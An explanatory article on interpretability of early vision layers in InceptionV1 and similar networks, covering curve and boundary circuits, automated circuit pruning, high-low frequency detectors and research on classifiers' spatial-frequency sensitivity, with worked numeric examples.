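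An invented example uses three positions in a row, each with inputs that detect rising, flat and falling segments. The line unit has a weight of 1 from the flat input at all three positions. The curve unit has a weight of 1 from the rising input on the left, the flat input in the middle and the falling input on the right, which together resemble the top of a circle. All other weights in these two units are −0.5. The corner unit has the same weights as the curve unit on the left and right, but a weight of −1 from the flat input in the middle. The table gives the responses after the ReLU.

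| Segments (left, middle, right) | Line unit | Curve unit | Corner unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat, flat, flat | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| rising, flat, falling | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| rising, none, falling | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| flat, flat, falling | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The line and curve units respond equally to the last pattern, which starts straight and then bends. Each segment that fits adds to a unit's weighted sum, so incomplete patterns still activate conv2d2 units. The negative weights help the units distinguish lines from curves, since without them the line unit would respond to every pattern with a flat segment.

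### Circles, triangles, curves and fur in the mixed layers

Mixed3a combines these shapes. The catalogue traces one of the layer's small circle detectors to curves and a primitive circle detector in conv2d2. The curves must bulge outwards on every side of the centre. If they bulged inwards at the same positions, they would form one of the evolutes that mixed3b detects. Triangle detectors combine lines with "shifted lines", which lie to one side of the receptive field's centre.

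Olah and colleagues examine the weights connecting the early curve detectors of mixed3a to the full curve detectors of mixed3b. When the two units have similar orientations, the expanded weights form a curve of strong positive values, surrounded by small negative values or zeros. Short curves that follow the later unit's preferred curve therefore excite it at each point along the path. Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it along the whole length.

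One early curve detector can fit at every point because the curve turns so little across the 5×5 grid. The grid's outermost positions are 32 pixels apart in the image, and a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns only about 31 degrees over that distance. If the early detector's orientation is slightly off, it fits one end of the curve better than the other, and the positive weights are often stronger at the better-fitting end.

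Spirals, S-shapes and divots in mixed3b also combine smaller curves, and differ largely in where each curve goes. The catalogue's fur units similarly combine fur precursors from mixed3a so that the fur converges like hair at a parting. This circuit may be specific to networks trained on ImageNet, where about a hundred of the categories are dog breeds.

### Recurring patterns

Olah and colleagues borrow the term "motif" from biology for a pattern that appears in many circuits. In one motif, "unioning over cases", a network detects several versions of something separately and then combines them. A complex Gabor unit does this with the two kinds of edge. In later layers, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, and further units respond to both.

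Another motif is equivariance, in which rotating the pattern a unit detects also rotates its weights. The curve detectors in mixed3b are a clear example. Understanding one detector's circuit largely explains the rest of the family. Researchers can test this by rotating one curve detector's circuit and checking whether it predicts the weights of the next.

Gabriel Goh, one of Olah's co-authors, found that inhibitory (negative) weights often make a unit more specific, as in the line example above. The left and right dog-head pathways also inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them.

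### Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand

The most ambitious test of weight reading is *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). Olah first wrote a curve-detecting network from scratch, and Cammarata expanded it for the article. In this clean-room design, the weights came from an understanding of the algorithm rather than from copying the trained values. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers.

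The hand-written network has about 50,000 weights and follows the sequence described above, combining Gabor filters into rough lines, rough lines into clearer lines and early curves, and those into full curves. At each step, positive weights lie along the shape that the new unit detects. Because each family consists of rotated copies, the program needs only one rule per family instead of a separate design for every unit.

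Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial and trained units on drawn curves and report that the artificial units "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the simple algorithm can produce the main behaviour, because a mistake in any layer could have spoiled the result.

However, the hand-written units are less robust to changes in colour and texture than the trained ones, which suggests that some of the smaller weights they omit are useful. Drawn curves mostly test shape, so they are unlikely to reveal this difference. Correlating the two sets of responses on photographs would measure the match over more of what the units do in ordinary use. Replacing the trained curve detectors with the hand-written ones and measuring the network's accuracy would test whether later layers could use them.

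### Where reading the weights fails

Expanded weights can miss effects that depend on a ReLU. Suppose one intermediate unit computes A − B, another computes B − A, and a later unit adds them. The expanded weights from A and B to the later unit are both zero because the two differences cancel, but with ReLUs the later unit responds whenever A and B differ.

For example, if a complex Gabor unit's inputs include perfectly opposite filters with equal weights, expanding its weights back to the pixels gives zero everywhere, although the unit responds to edges. *Visualizing Weights* reports a similar cancellation for unit 345 of mixed3b, a boundary detector that responds to a change of texture in either direction. The paper suggests taking the gradient for a particular image, counting only the active routes, or finding the largest gradient that any image can produce.

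Normalisation also complicates the tracing. After the first pooling step and again after conv2d2, InceptionV1 divides each unit's response by an amount that grows with the activity of other units numbered close to it in the layer. A unit can therefore weaken its neighbours' effect on the next layer even though no weight connects it to them.

Small weights pose a different problem because there are too many to inspect. If a unit has ten weights of 1 and 190 weights of 0.1, and all its inputs have a response of 1, the large weights contribute 10. The small ones contribute 19 if they are all positive, but if their signs are random, they typically add or subtract only about 1.4. Each weight has the same size in both cases, so a display of the top 50 inputs is not enough to determine whether the rest matter.

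Weights also do not show which inputs are active together. A circle detector and a complex Gabor unit can both have several strong positive inputs. The parts of a circle occur together, so the circle detector adds them up and responds most when all are present. Opposite Gabor filters can't both respond at the same position, so the complex Gabor unit effectively responds to either one. Distinguishing a combination from a set of alternatives requires recording the inputs' responses to photographs. These recordings also show whether an inhibitory input is ever active when the unit would otherwise respond. If it isn't, its negative weight has no effect after the ReLU.

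Polysemantic inputs make the weights ambiguous. InceptionV1's mixed4c layer has a fairly pure car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. A positive weight from one of those units could concern dogs, cars or both. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets the network use fewer units, because a later layer can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* likewise identifies polysemantic units as a main obstacle to reading a language model's weights directly.

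### Finding circuits automatically

Automated methods rank connections by how much they affect a chosen response to actual images, rather than by L2 norm, and remove those with the least effect. Researchers can then trace a unit back to the pixels without choosing the connections by eye.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, apply this approach to single units. They treat the whole grid of weights from one channel to another as one connection and score it by averaging |a · ∂f/∂a| over positions, where a is the connection's contribution at a position and f is the target unit's response. Removing the connection changes a to zero, so this product estimates the resulting change in f. They keep the highest-scoring connections without retraining the network, which could otherwise learn a new way to compute the same response.

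They tested the method on four networks trained on ImageNet, including an Inception model, and on a version of AlexNet trained to have sparser weights. In each, they chose 60 random units from the third convolutional layer onwards and measured the absolute correlation between each unit's original responses to 2,000 photographs and those of its pruned circuit. Pruning with their method or with either of two other gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than keeping the largest weights. Weight size, the usual starting point for manual tracing, is therefore an imperfect guide to what a unit uses.

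Some circuits were very small. For unit 56 in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 connections were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the unit's original ones. The circuit seemed mainly to respond to a magenta dot at the middle right of the receptive field, although the unit's feature visualisation suggested something much more complex. This example is not typical, because other units lost their original responses much sooner as connections were removed.

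The method can also test whether a unit combines separate parts. In AlexNet's fourth layer, Hamblin and colleagues found a unit that detects concentric circles and extracted the connections behind its response to an arc at one angle. This circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes at that angle but not to arcs at other angles. A circuit for a second angle shared less than a tenth of its connections with the first. This supports the idea that the network builds circles from distinct curves. Right-angled corners inhibited the unit, and further pruning isolated separate circuits for that inhibition.

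The same approach can separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. One unit in the fifth layer of the sparser AlexNet responded to both terriers and metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues extracted a circuit for each. The two circuits shared their first-layer connections but diverged in later layers, and each preserved the unit's response to its own kind of image at much higher sparsity than its response to the other kind. When they instead split the same images at random into two mixed groups, the circuits for those groups overlapped heavily, as expected if the separation depended on what the images showed.

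Other methods start from a concept instead of a unit. Rajaram and colleagues introduced one in *Automatic discovery of visual circuits* (2024). According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), the user supplies a few example images, and the program repeatedly refines a set of connections, using activations multiplied by gradients, to produce a single circuit for all the examples. *Granular Concept Circuits* instead looks for separate circuits for finer concepts, which should make it easier to see whether an apparently single concept has several parts.

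*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* prunes connections to each of AlexNet's 1,000 category outputs. Its metric, circuit substitution accuracy, measures how well a pruned circuit preserves an output's original function. These circuits end at the last layer, so the result is of little use for understanding individual early units, but it is a useful comparison for how many connections a network can lose.

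| Method | Target | Measure of faithfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Curve Circuits* | Curve detectors in mixed3b | Responses to drawn curves | Approximate match across radii and orientations |
| Hamblin and colleagues | One unit in AlexNet's third layer | Correlation over 2,000 photographs | High correlation with 13 of 12,864 connections |
| *Dissecting sparse circuits* | AlexNet's category outputs | Circuit substitution accuracy | 85% of the unpruned score with 5.0% of connections (median) |

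These results are not directly comparable, and correlation is a fairly lenient measure. A circuit whose responses were all half the original size would have a perfect correlation, and so would one with every sign reversed, because Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value. They also used the same 2,000 photographs to choose the connections and score the circuit. A catalogue should report the correlation on new photographs and the average difference in response, which would reveal a change of scale or sign.

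Research on circuits has since moved towards other architectures and stronger guarantees. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) concerns faithful circuits in vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) concerns guarantees that a circuit is stable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) discusses an approach from language models that could help with polysemantic units, in which researchers replace a network's units with interpretable features and then trace circuits between those features. For early vision, this would require a new set of features in each layer, and the cataloguer would have to check that these features preserve the original responses before interpreting any weights between them.

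## High-low frequency detectors and sensitivity to spatial frequency

Fifteen units in mixed3a respond where a fine pattern on one side meets a coarse pattern or blur on the other. They are harder to anticipate than most of the circuits traced so far, which compute something a person might have guessed, such as a line made of edge segments. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues explain that they did not expect to find such units, whereas neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. Because no earlier finding supported the label "high-low frequency detector", the evidence for it comes entirely from tests of the units themselves.

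### Testing an unexpected label

The feature visualisations suggested the label, since each showed high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other. To look for other patterns that might excite unit 136, the researchers also generated images with a diversity term, which penalises similarity. All of these images showed the same contrast between high and low frequency. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but these were probably outside the unit's effective receptive field.

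Many of the photographs that most excited unit 136 showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. The unit also responded to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, where the frequency changes without one object ending and another beginning. These responses count against calling the unit a detector of objects in focus or of object borders, although the first group of crops alone would fit either description.

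For the third test, the researchers measured tuning curves with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied the orientation of the whole image and the ratio between the two frequencies, the latter partly to check that the orientation result did not depend on one particular pair of patterns. Each unit responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. Line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees because a line looks the same upside down, but turning a high-low image upside down swaps its two sides, so the family needs a separate unit for each direction of change.

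*Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) measures the frequency tuning of single units in trained networks with a method adapted from neuroscience. The method uses ring-shaped gratings, so that orientation doesn't affect the result, and plots each unit's average response against the frequency of the rings. This suits a unit that responds most to one frequency across its receptive field, but it would miss high-low frequency detectors. They need two frequencies at once, so they would respond weakly to every grating and appear insensitive to frequency.

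### How the network builds the detectors

A network could give these units their orientation in at least two ways. It could take inputs that respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle and place them on opposite sides of the border, in which case each input would excite the unit on one side and inhibit it on the other. It could also take inputs that already detect a small change of texture in one direction and line them up along the border, in which case each input would have a stripe of positive weights there.

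The weights support the first circuit. Most of the conv2d2 units with strong weights to unit 110 of mixed3a either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The same two groups of conv2d2 units, one detecting fine textures and the other coarse ones, supply all the high-low frequency detectors, in a different spatial arrangement for each. Schubert and colleagues also noticed that the weights in each column follow a 1–2–1 pattern, like a Sobel filter's. This makes sense because these units compare frequency on two sides much as a Sobel filter compares brightness.

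To check that the two groups were real, the researchers used a one-sided version of non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the weight from input unit i at position p as

W(p, i) ≈ S_HF(p) · C_HF(i) + S_LF(p) · C_LF(i)

Each list C records how much every input unit belongs to a factor, and each map S records how that factor affects the detector at every position. The method is "one-sided" because only C has to be non-negative, while values in S can have either sign. The researchers named the factors HF and LF, for high and low frequency, after examining them.

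The five largest values in C_HF range from 0.93 to 0.55, and those in C_LF range from 0.44 to 0.34, so the low-frequency factor is spread more evenly over its leading units. The difference in overall size between the two lists means little, because doubling every value in C and halving every value in S gives the same weights.

The researchers then tested the factors directly with images that had a single frequency throughout. They rotated the images and averaged each factor's response over all orientations. The HF factor responded to high frequencies and the LF factor to low ones, and orientation had little effect on either response. The wavelengths ranged from the full width of the image to a tenth of it. On a 224-pixel image, a tenth is about 22 pixels, slightly more than the 19-pixel receptive field of a conv2d2 unit. If the test images were that size, extending the curves to wavelengths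 of a few pixels would be worthwhile, because such wavelengths are common in fur and fabric.

The two spatial maps are nearly equal and opposite, so wherever the HF factor excites a detector, the LF factor inhibits it by about the same amount. The method partly explains this symmetry. If the true weights were a single spatial map multiplied by a single list of positive and negative values, the factorisation would have to split the list in two and give the halves exactly opposite maps, because C can't contain negative values. The symmetry is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. However, the single-frequency images confirmed that the inputs in one half prefer fine textures and those in the other prefer coarse ones, which the method does not require.

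### A worked example

An invented detector for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right illustrates the comparison. The HF factor has a weight of 1 on the left and −0.9 on the right, and the LF factor has a weight of −0.9 on the left and 1 on the right. A fine texture produces a response of 1 in the HF factor and 0.2 in the LF factor. A coarse texture produces 0.2 in the HF factor and 1 in the LF factor. A blank area produces zero in both, and the bias is zero.

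| Left side, right side | HF left | HF right | LF left | LF right | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, coarse (matching) | 1.00 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Fine, fine (uniform) | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Coarse, coarse (uniform) | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Coarse, fine (reversed) | 0.20 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.20 | −1.40 | 0 |
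| Fine, blank | 1.00 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Fine, same texture at 30% contrast | 1.00 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In a uniform texture, the excitation from one side almost cancels the inhibition from the other. The small remainder comes from a slight asymmetry in the weights, and a bias of −0.12 would remove it. Swapping the two sides makes the sum negative, so detecting the opposite change requires another unit.

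The last two rows suggest controls for a real unit. A fine texture beside a blank area produces half the matching response, so a strong response to this image wouldn't by itself show that the unit detects low frequencies. In the last row, both sides have the same frequency and differ only in contrast, but the response is still more than a third of the maximum. Experimenters should therefore keep contrast equal on both sides when varying frequency, then vary contrast with frequency fixed. Blurring a photograph lowers contrast as well as removing fine detail, so photographs of objects against blurred backgrounds can't separate the effects of frequency and contrast.

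### Exceptions and approximations in the circuit

A 1×1 bottleneck sits between conv2d2 and this branch of mixed3a, so the researchers had to factorise expanded weights. They suggest that the bottleneck may be one reason the two factors are so clean, since it already forces the network to combine inputs into fewer channels before arranging them in space. They found similar factors in networks without the bottleneck, so the bottleneck probably doesn't create them.

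The researchers also factorised the connections from conv2d1, an earlier layer, and again recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor. They acknowledge that expanded weights, which leave out the non-linear operations in between, approximate the network's behaviour poorly. They use these weights to estimate how an earlier unit would influence later ones if the units in between were active.

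Unit 181 of conv2d2 does not clearly belong to either factor. It detects a contrast between textures, so it already has a spatial structure. If unit 70 of mixed3a used that structure, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, unit 181 contributes much as the fine-texture units do, perhaps with a slight positive effect overall. The researchers suggest that it may respond more strongly to high frequencies. If so, unit 70 uses unit 181 as a fine-texture detector, although texture contrast better describes what excites unit 181.

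The HF factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why the fine side of the visualisations contains only those colours. Running colour and greyscale versions of each visualisation through the network would test whether the detectors depend on colour. If the responses were nearly equal, colour would not belong in the description of the family.

### Similar units in other networks

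Schubert and colleagues found similar units in three other networks trained on photographs. They matched single units, which is a stricter test than searching for combinations of units that could imitate a detector.

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

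Depth here means the layer's position divided by the total number of layers. The agreement is striking but less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers. Finding the units one layer earlier or later would have changed AlexNet's figure by more than ten percentage points.

Each network has a family of detectors that together cover all directions. The researchers also factorised the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, and in each network they found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor with nearly opposite maps. AlexNet's detectors are in its second layer, so they combine first-layer filters directly, without intermediate texture units like those in conv2d2. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, the researchers found candidate detectors for only three directions. This is a modest change of training data, because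 these photographs still contain blur and texture.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for the same information across whole layers rather than in particular units. They collected the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1, keeping only the top 0.001 per cent, and added an equal number of random photographs. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use all of a layer's responses, on a ResNet-18 network to tell the two sets apart. The probes were most accurate in the third of the network's four main stages, which is deeper than a third of the way through. This does not contradict the depths in the table, because a probe can succeed by combining many units.

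Konz and colleagues also retrained the network after removing the 10,000 photographs that had contributed most to the probe's predictions, and its accuracy did not change. This suggests that networks learn the contrast from a wide range of photographs rather than a few special ones. But the test set had only 20 images, so one more error would lower accuracy by five points, and smaller effects could go unnoticed. Because a probe could succeed merely by detecting object boundaries, the researchers ran a separate test against images of ordinary boundaries. The same comparison would be useful for any test set built from the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Konz and colleagues also note that recordings from mouse cortex show an arguably similar feature in biological neurons.

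### Whether classifiers favour high frequencies

High-low frequency detectors respond where spatial frequency changes within an image. Other research measures how much a whole classifier's final answer depends on different frequencies, from coarse to fine detail. These studies usually measure frequency in cycles per image, the number of light–dark alternations across the full width.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a Fourier transform to split each CIFAR-10 photograph into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. A trained network classified some photographs correctly from the high-frequency part, which looks almost black to a person, but incorrectly from the low-frequency part, which looks nearly normal. Wang (2020) reports about 600 such photographs in a shorter article with the same title,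 and cautions that the result does not show a built-in preference for high frequencies. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so a network is not limited to the patterns people can see.

The team's other results favour low frequencies. Networks trained only on the low-frequency parts of images correctly classified 62 to 77 per cent of the original test photographs, depending on where the researchers divided low from high frequencies. Networks trained only on the high-frequency parts reached 20 per cent at best and were otherwise close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. During ordinary training, the network also learned to use low frequencies before high ones.

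Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found seemingly the opposite on ImageNet in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Their networks classified more than half of the photographs correctly from high frequencies that are nearly invisible to people. The results probably differ largely because Yin and colleagues filtered both the training and the test photographs, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on unfiltered ones. High frequencies can therefore carry plenty of information about the label even if a network trained on them learns little that applies to unfiltered photographs.

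Both studies chose their own dividing line between high and low frequencies. The choice matters because photographs contain much more energy at low frequencies, so two bands of equal width can hold very different amounts of that energy. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) instead divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy. They removed one band at a time from the test images and measured the loss of accuracy, using three types of network and four image datasets.

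The middle and fairly high bands mattered most on two sets of 32-pixel images, while lower frequencies generally mattered more on larger photographs of animals and faces. When the researchers divided the loss of accuracy from removing each band by the distortion it caused, the middle and high bands had the larger effect in every set. They found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and suggest "mid-frequency" as a better name for the pattern they found. The results varied far more between sets of images than between types of network, and depth made little difference.

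Other work also points to the training images. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, argue from theory and experiments that networks are sensitive to low frequencies because natural images have most of their power there. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient, and found that sensitivity depended on the dataset, training method and architecture. Wang and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which InceptionV1 lacks, made a network use more high-frequency information. A general claim that classifiers prefer high frequencies therefore can't be assumed to apply to InceptionV1.

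### Robustness and the human frequency channel

Frequency sensitivity matters in practice because real-world images contain noise, fog and blur. Yin and colleagues measured it by adding single waves of equal strength to the test images, one at a time, and plotting the error rate for every frequency and orientation. Ordinary classifiers made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random noise to the training images made a network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

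Training with noise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with added shot noise, a grainy disturbance, from 68 to 92 per cent, but lowered it in simulated fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, from 90 to 72 per cent. Fog evidently also differs from noise in ways that a frequency spectrum does not capture, because training a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74 to 46 per cent.

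Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues compared networks with people in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), using critical band masking, a method from the study of hearing. They had 14 people and 76 networks sort low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories, and added noise confined to one octave, a range in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. For each octave, they measured the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. Noise does the most harm at the frequencies an observer relies on, so a bell-shaped curve fitted to these thresholds gives the width of the observer's "channel".

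The human channel was 1 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 to almost 6 octaves. The noise bands were an octave wide, so the test could hardly have measured a narrower human channel, but this does not affect the large gap between people and networks. Networks with narrower channels also tended to classify objects more by shape than by texture, as people do. Channel width accounted for 29 per cent of the variation between networks in this preference for shape.

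Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. However, they also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, made networks more resistant to such alterations but widened their channels further.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the idea more directly. They first studied networks trained to match activity in regions of the human visual system. Among these networks and their controls, those that relied more on the human channel were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The researchers then trained other networks to rely on that channel by scrambling the rest of the spectrum in some of the training images. These networks were no more robust, and some were less so. Training networks to rely on low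 frequencies improved robustness a little. The correlation therefore seems to be a side effect of learning more human-like responses, so frequency measurements should be used cautiously as evidence of a cause.

Filtering may still make a network behave more like people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports closer agreement with people's responses after restricting images to a range of frequencies matched to human vision. Agreement with people is a different measure from robustness, so both results can be right.

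### Whether early units explain a network's sensitivity

No published study appears to have traced a whole network's frequency sensitivity to particular early units. The closest attempt, by Wang and colleagues, concerns first-layer filters in general. They reason that a smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, passes on little high-frequency information. They add that the relationship is unclear in later layers, where filters do not act directly on the image.

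They found that a network with adversarial training had smoother first-layer filters. Smoothing an ordinary network's filters after training raised its accuracy under one standard attack from 0.3 to only 8.6 per cent at the strongest setting, compared with 40.3 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. Smooth filters may therefore contribute to robustness, but they account for little of it.

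In *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (2020), networks trained on images blurred toward the periphery relied mostly on low spatial frequencies, although their first layers still contained Gabor filters for high ones. Later layers apparently made little use of those filters. The presence of a unit that detects fine detail therefore does not show that the network's output depends on it.

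Studies of intermediate layers don't identify the units either. Yin and colleagues measured how much each added wave changed the output of a whole layer, including the first layer, so their measurement combines all of a layer's units into one number. *Beyond Compression* (2026) examines at which layers frequency information becomes easier or harder to recover, and whether the change is larger than a reduction in the number of dimensions would cause.

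"Low frequency" also means different things in the two kinds of research. Shao and colleagues use it for fewer than 3.5 cycles per image, or wavelengths above 64 pixels in a 224-pixel image. The high-low frequency detectors examined here have receptive fields at most 43 pixels wide, so less than one full cycle of such a wave fits inside them. The human channel, at 28 to 56 cycles per image, has wavelengths of 4 to 8 pixels, which even the 7-pixel filters of conv2d0 can detect.

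A direct test would be to fix the fifteen detectors in mixed3a at their average responses and repeat the measurements of Yin and Subramanian. Doing the same with fifteen other randomly chosen units from the layer would show how much of any change was specific to these detectors. The effect on sensitivity to noise may well be small, because many other units in the layer also respond to texture. A larger effect seems more likely for photographs in which a change of focus is the main sign of an object's edge.

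## Boundary units, texture units and the combination of cues

High-low frequency detectors mainly help the next layer detect object boundaries. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks the units of mixed3b by the combined strength (L2 norm) of their weights from all fifteen detectors, and eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries of some kind. How far this exceeds chance depends on how common boundary detectors are in the layer. If they made up a tenth of it, twenty random units would include about two. The fifteen detectors also feed units that respond to bumps, divots, lines and curves, and at least one texture unit.

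### Telling a boundary detector from an edge detector

The distinction between edges and boundaries predates these networks. *Learning to detect natural image boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defines a boundary as a line where the pixels on one side belong to a different object or surface from those on the other, and an edge as an abrupt change in a simple property such as brightness or colour. A zebra's stripes create edges within a single surface, while a grey cat on a grey carpet has a boundary with little change in brightness or colour. The Canny detector, a classic program that looks for steps in brightness, responds throughout textured regions and misses the border between two textures of similar brightness.

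An experimenter can find out which kind of detector a unit is by testing it with an image whose left and right halves differ in only one cue.

| Cue | Left half, right half | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Dark grey, light grey | Colour |
| Colour | Orange, azure | Brightness |
| Texture | Short diagonal strokes at random positions, the same kind of strokes mirrored | Brightness, contrast, frequency |
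| Frequency | Fine pattern, coarse pattern | Brightness, contrast |
| Line endings | Thin horizontal lines, the same lines moved down by half their spacing | Everything within each half |

Each image needs a version with the halves swapped and a control with no border. If the two orders give responses r₁ and r₂, the ratio |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂) is 0 for a unit that responds equally to both orders and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A boundary detector should respond to several of the five cues with a ratio near 0. Both results are needed. For example, a complex Gabor unit also responds equally whichever side is dark, but it should respond weakly when only the frequency changes.

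Even a unit that passes every test may respond to shadows, which change brightness without a change of object. Photographs with hand-drawn outlines can reveal this. In *A systematic comparison between visual cues for boundary detection* (Mély, Kim and colleagues, 2016), five annotators traced the object boundaries in 100 scenes, and a second set of tracings covered every edge, including shadows. A boundary unit's responses should match the object-boundary tracings better than the tracings of all edges.

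### Unit 345 of mixed3b

Unit 345 detects vertical boundaries. Its positive inputs include edge detectors, colour-contrast units, end-of-line units and high-low frequency detectors. The weights from the high-low frequency detectors form a vertical line, and they are strong both for detectors that prefer fine detail on the left and for those that prefer it on the right. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows the same grouping in three other boundary units, 376, 368 and 151, where detectors with the same orientation have similar weights whichever side is fine. (Sparse autoencoders split unit 376 into more specific features.)

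A hypothetical unit of this kind has a bias of −0.5 and weights of 1 from edges, 0.8 from colour contrast, 0.6 from line endings and 0.9 from each direction of frequency change.

| Image patch | Edge | Colour | Line endings | Fine on left | Fine on right | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong edge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fine texture, then coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Coarse texture, then fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
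| Faint edge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four faint cues | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.49 |

Four cues that are each too faint to activate the unit on their own together produce nearly the same response as one strong edge. This is useful in photographs, where several properties often change slightly at an object's border. Testing with only single-cue images may therefore underestimate a real unit's sensitivity, so a test set should include some combinations of faint cues.

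Negative weights make some boundary units selective for a more specific shape. Unit 314 is a "double boundary" detector. High-low frequency detectors excite it where the pattern it detects has a boundary and inhibit it where the surface in that pattern continues. If a unit detected a vertical strip such as a fence post, frequency changes along the two sides would excite it and a change across the middle would inhibit it, because an unbroken post has the same texture above and below.

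A lack of inhibition is only indirect evidence that a surface is continuous. The inhibiting detectors are inactive on a continuous surface, so the negative weights have no effect, but they are also inactive on a blank wall. The unit therefore still needs positive evidence that a strip is there. To test the inhibition in unit 314, an experimenter could start with an image that excites the unit, add a horizontal change of texture where the weights are negative, and see whether the response falls.

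### Engineered detectors that combine cues

Martin and colleagues built a boundary detector by hand that makes similar comparisons. At each pixel, the program draws a small disc, cuts it in half along a diameter, and compares the two halves. It repeats this for eight orientations and three sizes. For brightness, it makes a histogram of the values in each half, g and h, and calculates

χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ_i (g_i − h_i)² / (g_i + h_i)

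The result is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap. If the left half has proportions (0.5, 0.5, 0) in three bins and the right half has (0, 0.5, 0.5), the difference is ½ × (0.25/0.5 + 0 + 0.25/0.5) = 0.5. Swapping the halves gives the same result because the formula squares each difference. Unit 345 is also insensitive to direction, because it adds separate inputs for the two directions.

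The program compares colour in the same way, once for red–green and once for yellow–blue. For texture, it applies 13 filters, made up of six pairs of oriented filters similar to Gabor filters and one centre-surround filter. It then groups similar sets of 13 responses into types called textons, labels every pixel with its nearest texton, and compares how often each label occurs in the two halves. A fourth measure uses the oriented filters directly to detect brightness edges.

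In the texture comparison, the measured difference is often larger on either side of an ordinary brightness edge than on the edge itself, because the edge has bands of unusual textons along it. Martin and colleagues had to add a step that merges the two peaks. Sliding a plain edge across the receptive field of a boundary unit in a network would show whether its response has the same double peak.

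Martin and colleagues combined the cues with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability. They fitted the weights using 200 photographs that people had divided into objects and parts. The combined detector outperformed earlier methods, and their main conclusions were that a simple linear model was adequate for combining cues and that the detector had to treat texture explicitly. Both conclusions fit the circuit of unit 345. A unit computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so a single layer can combine cues well enough if earlier layers have already measured texture and frequency.

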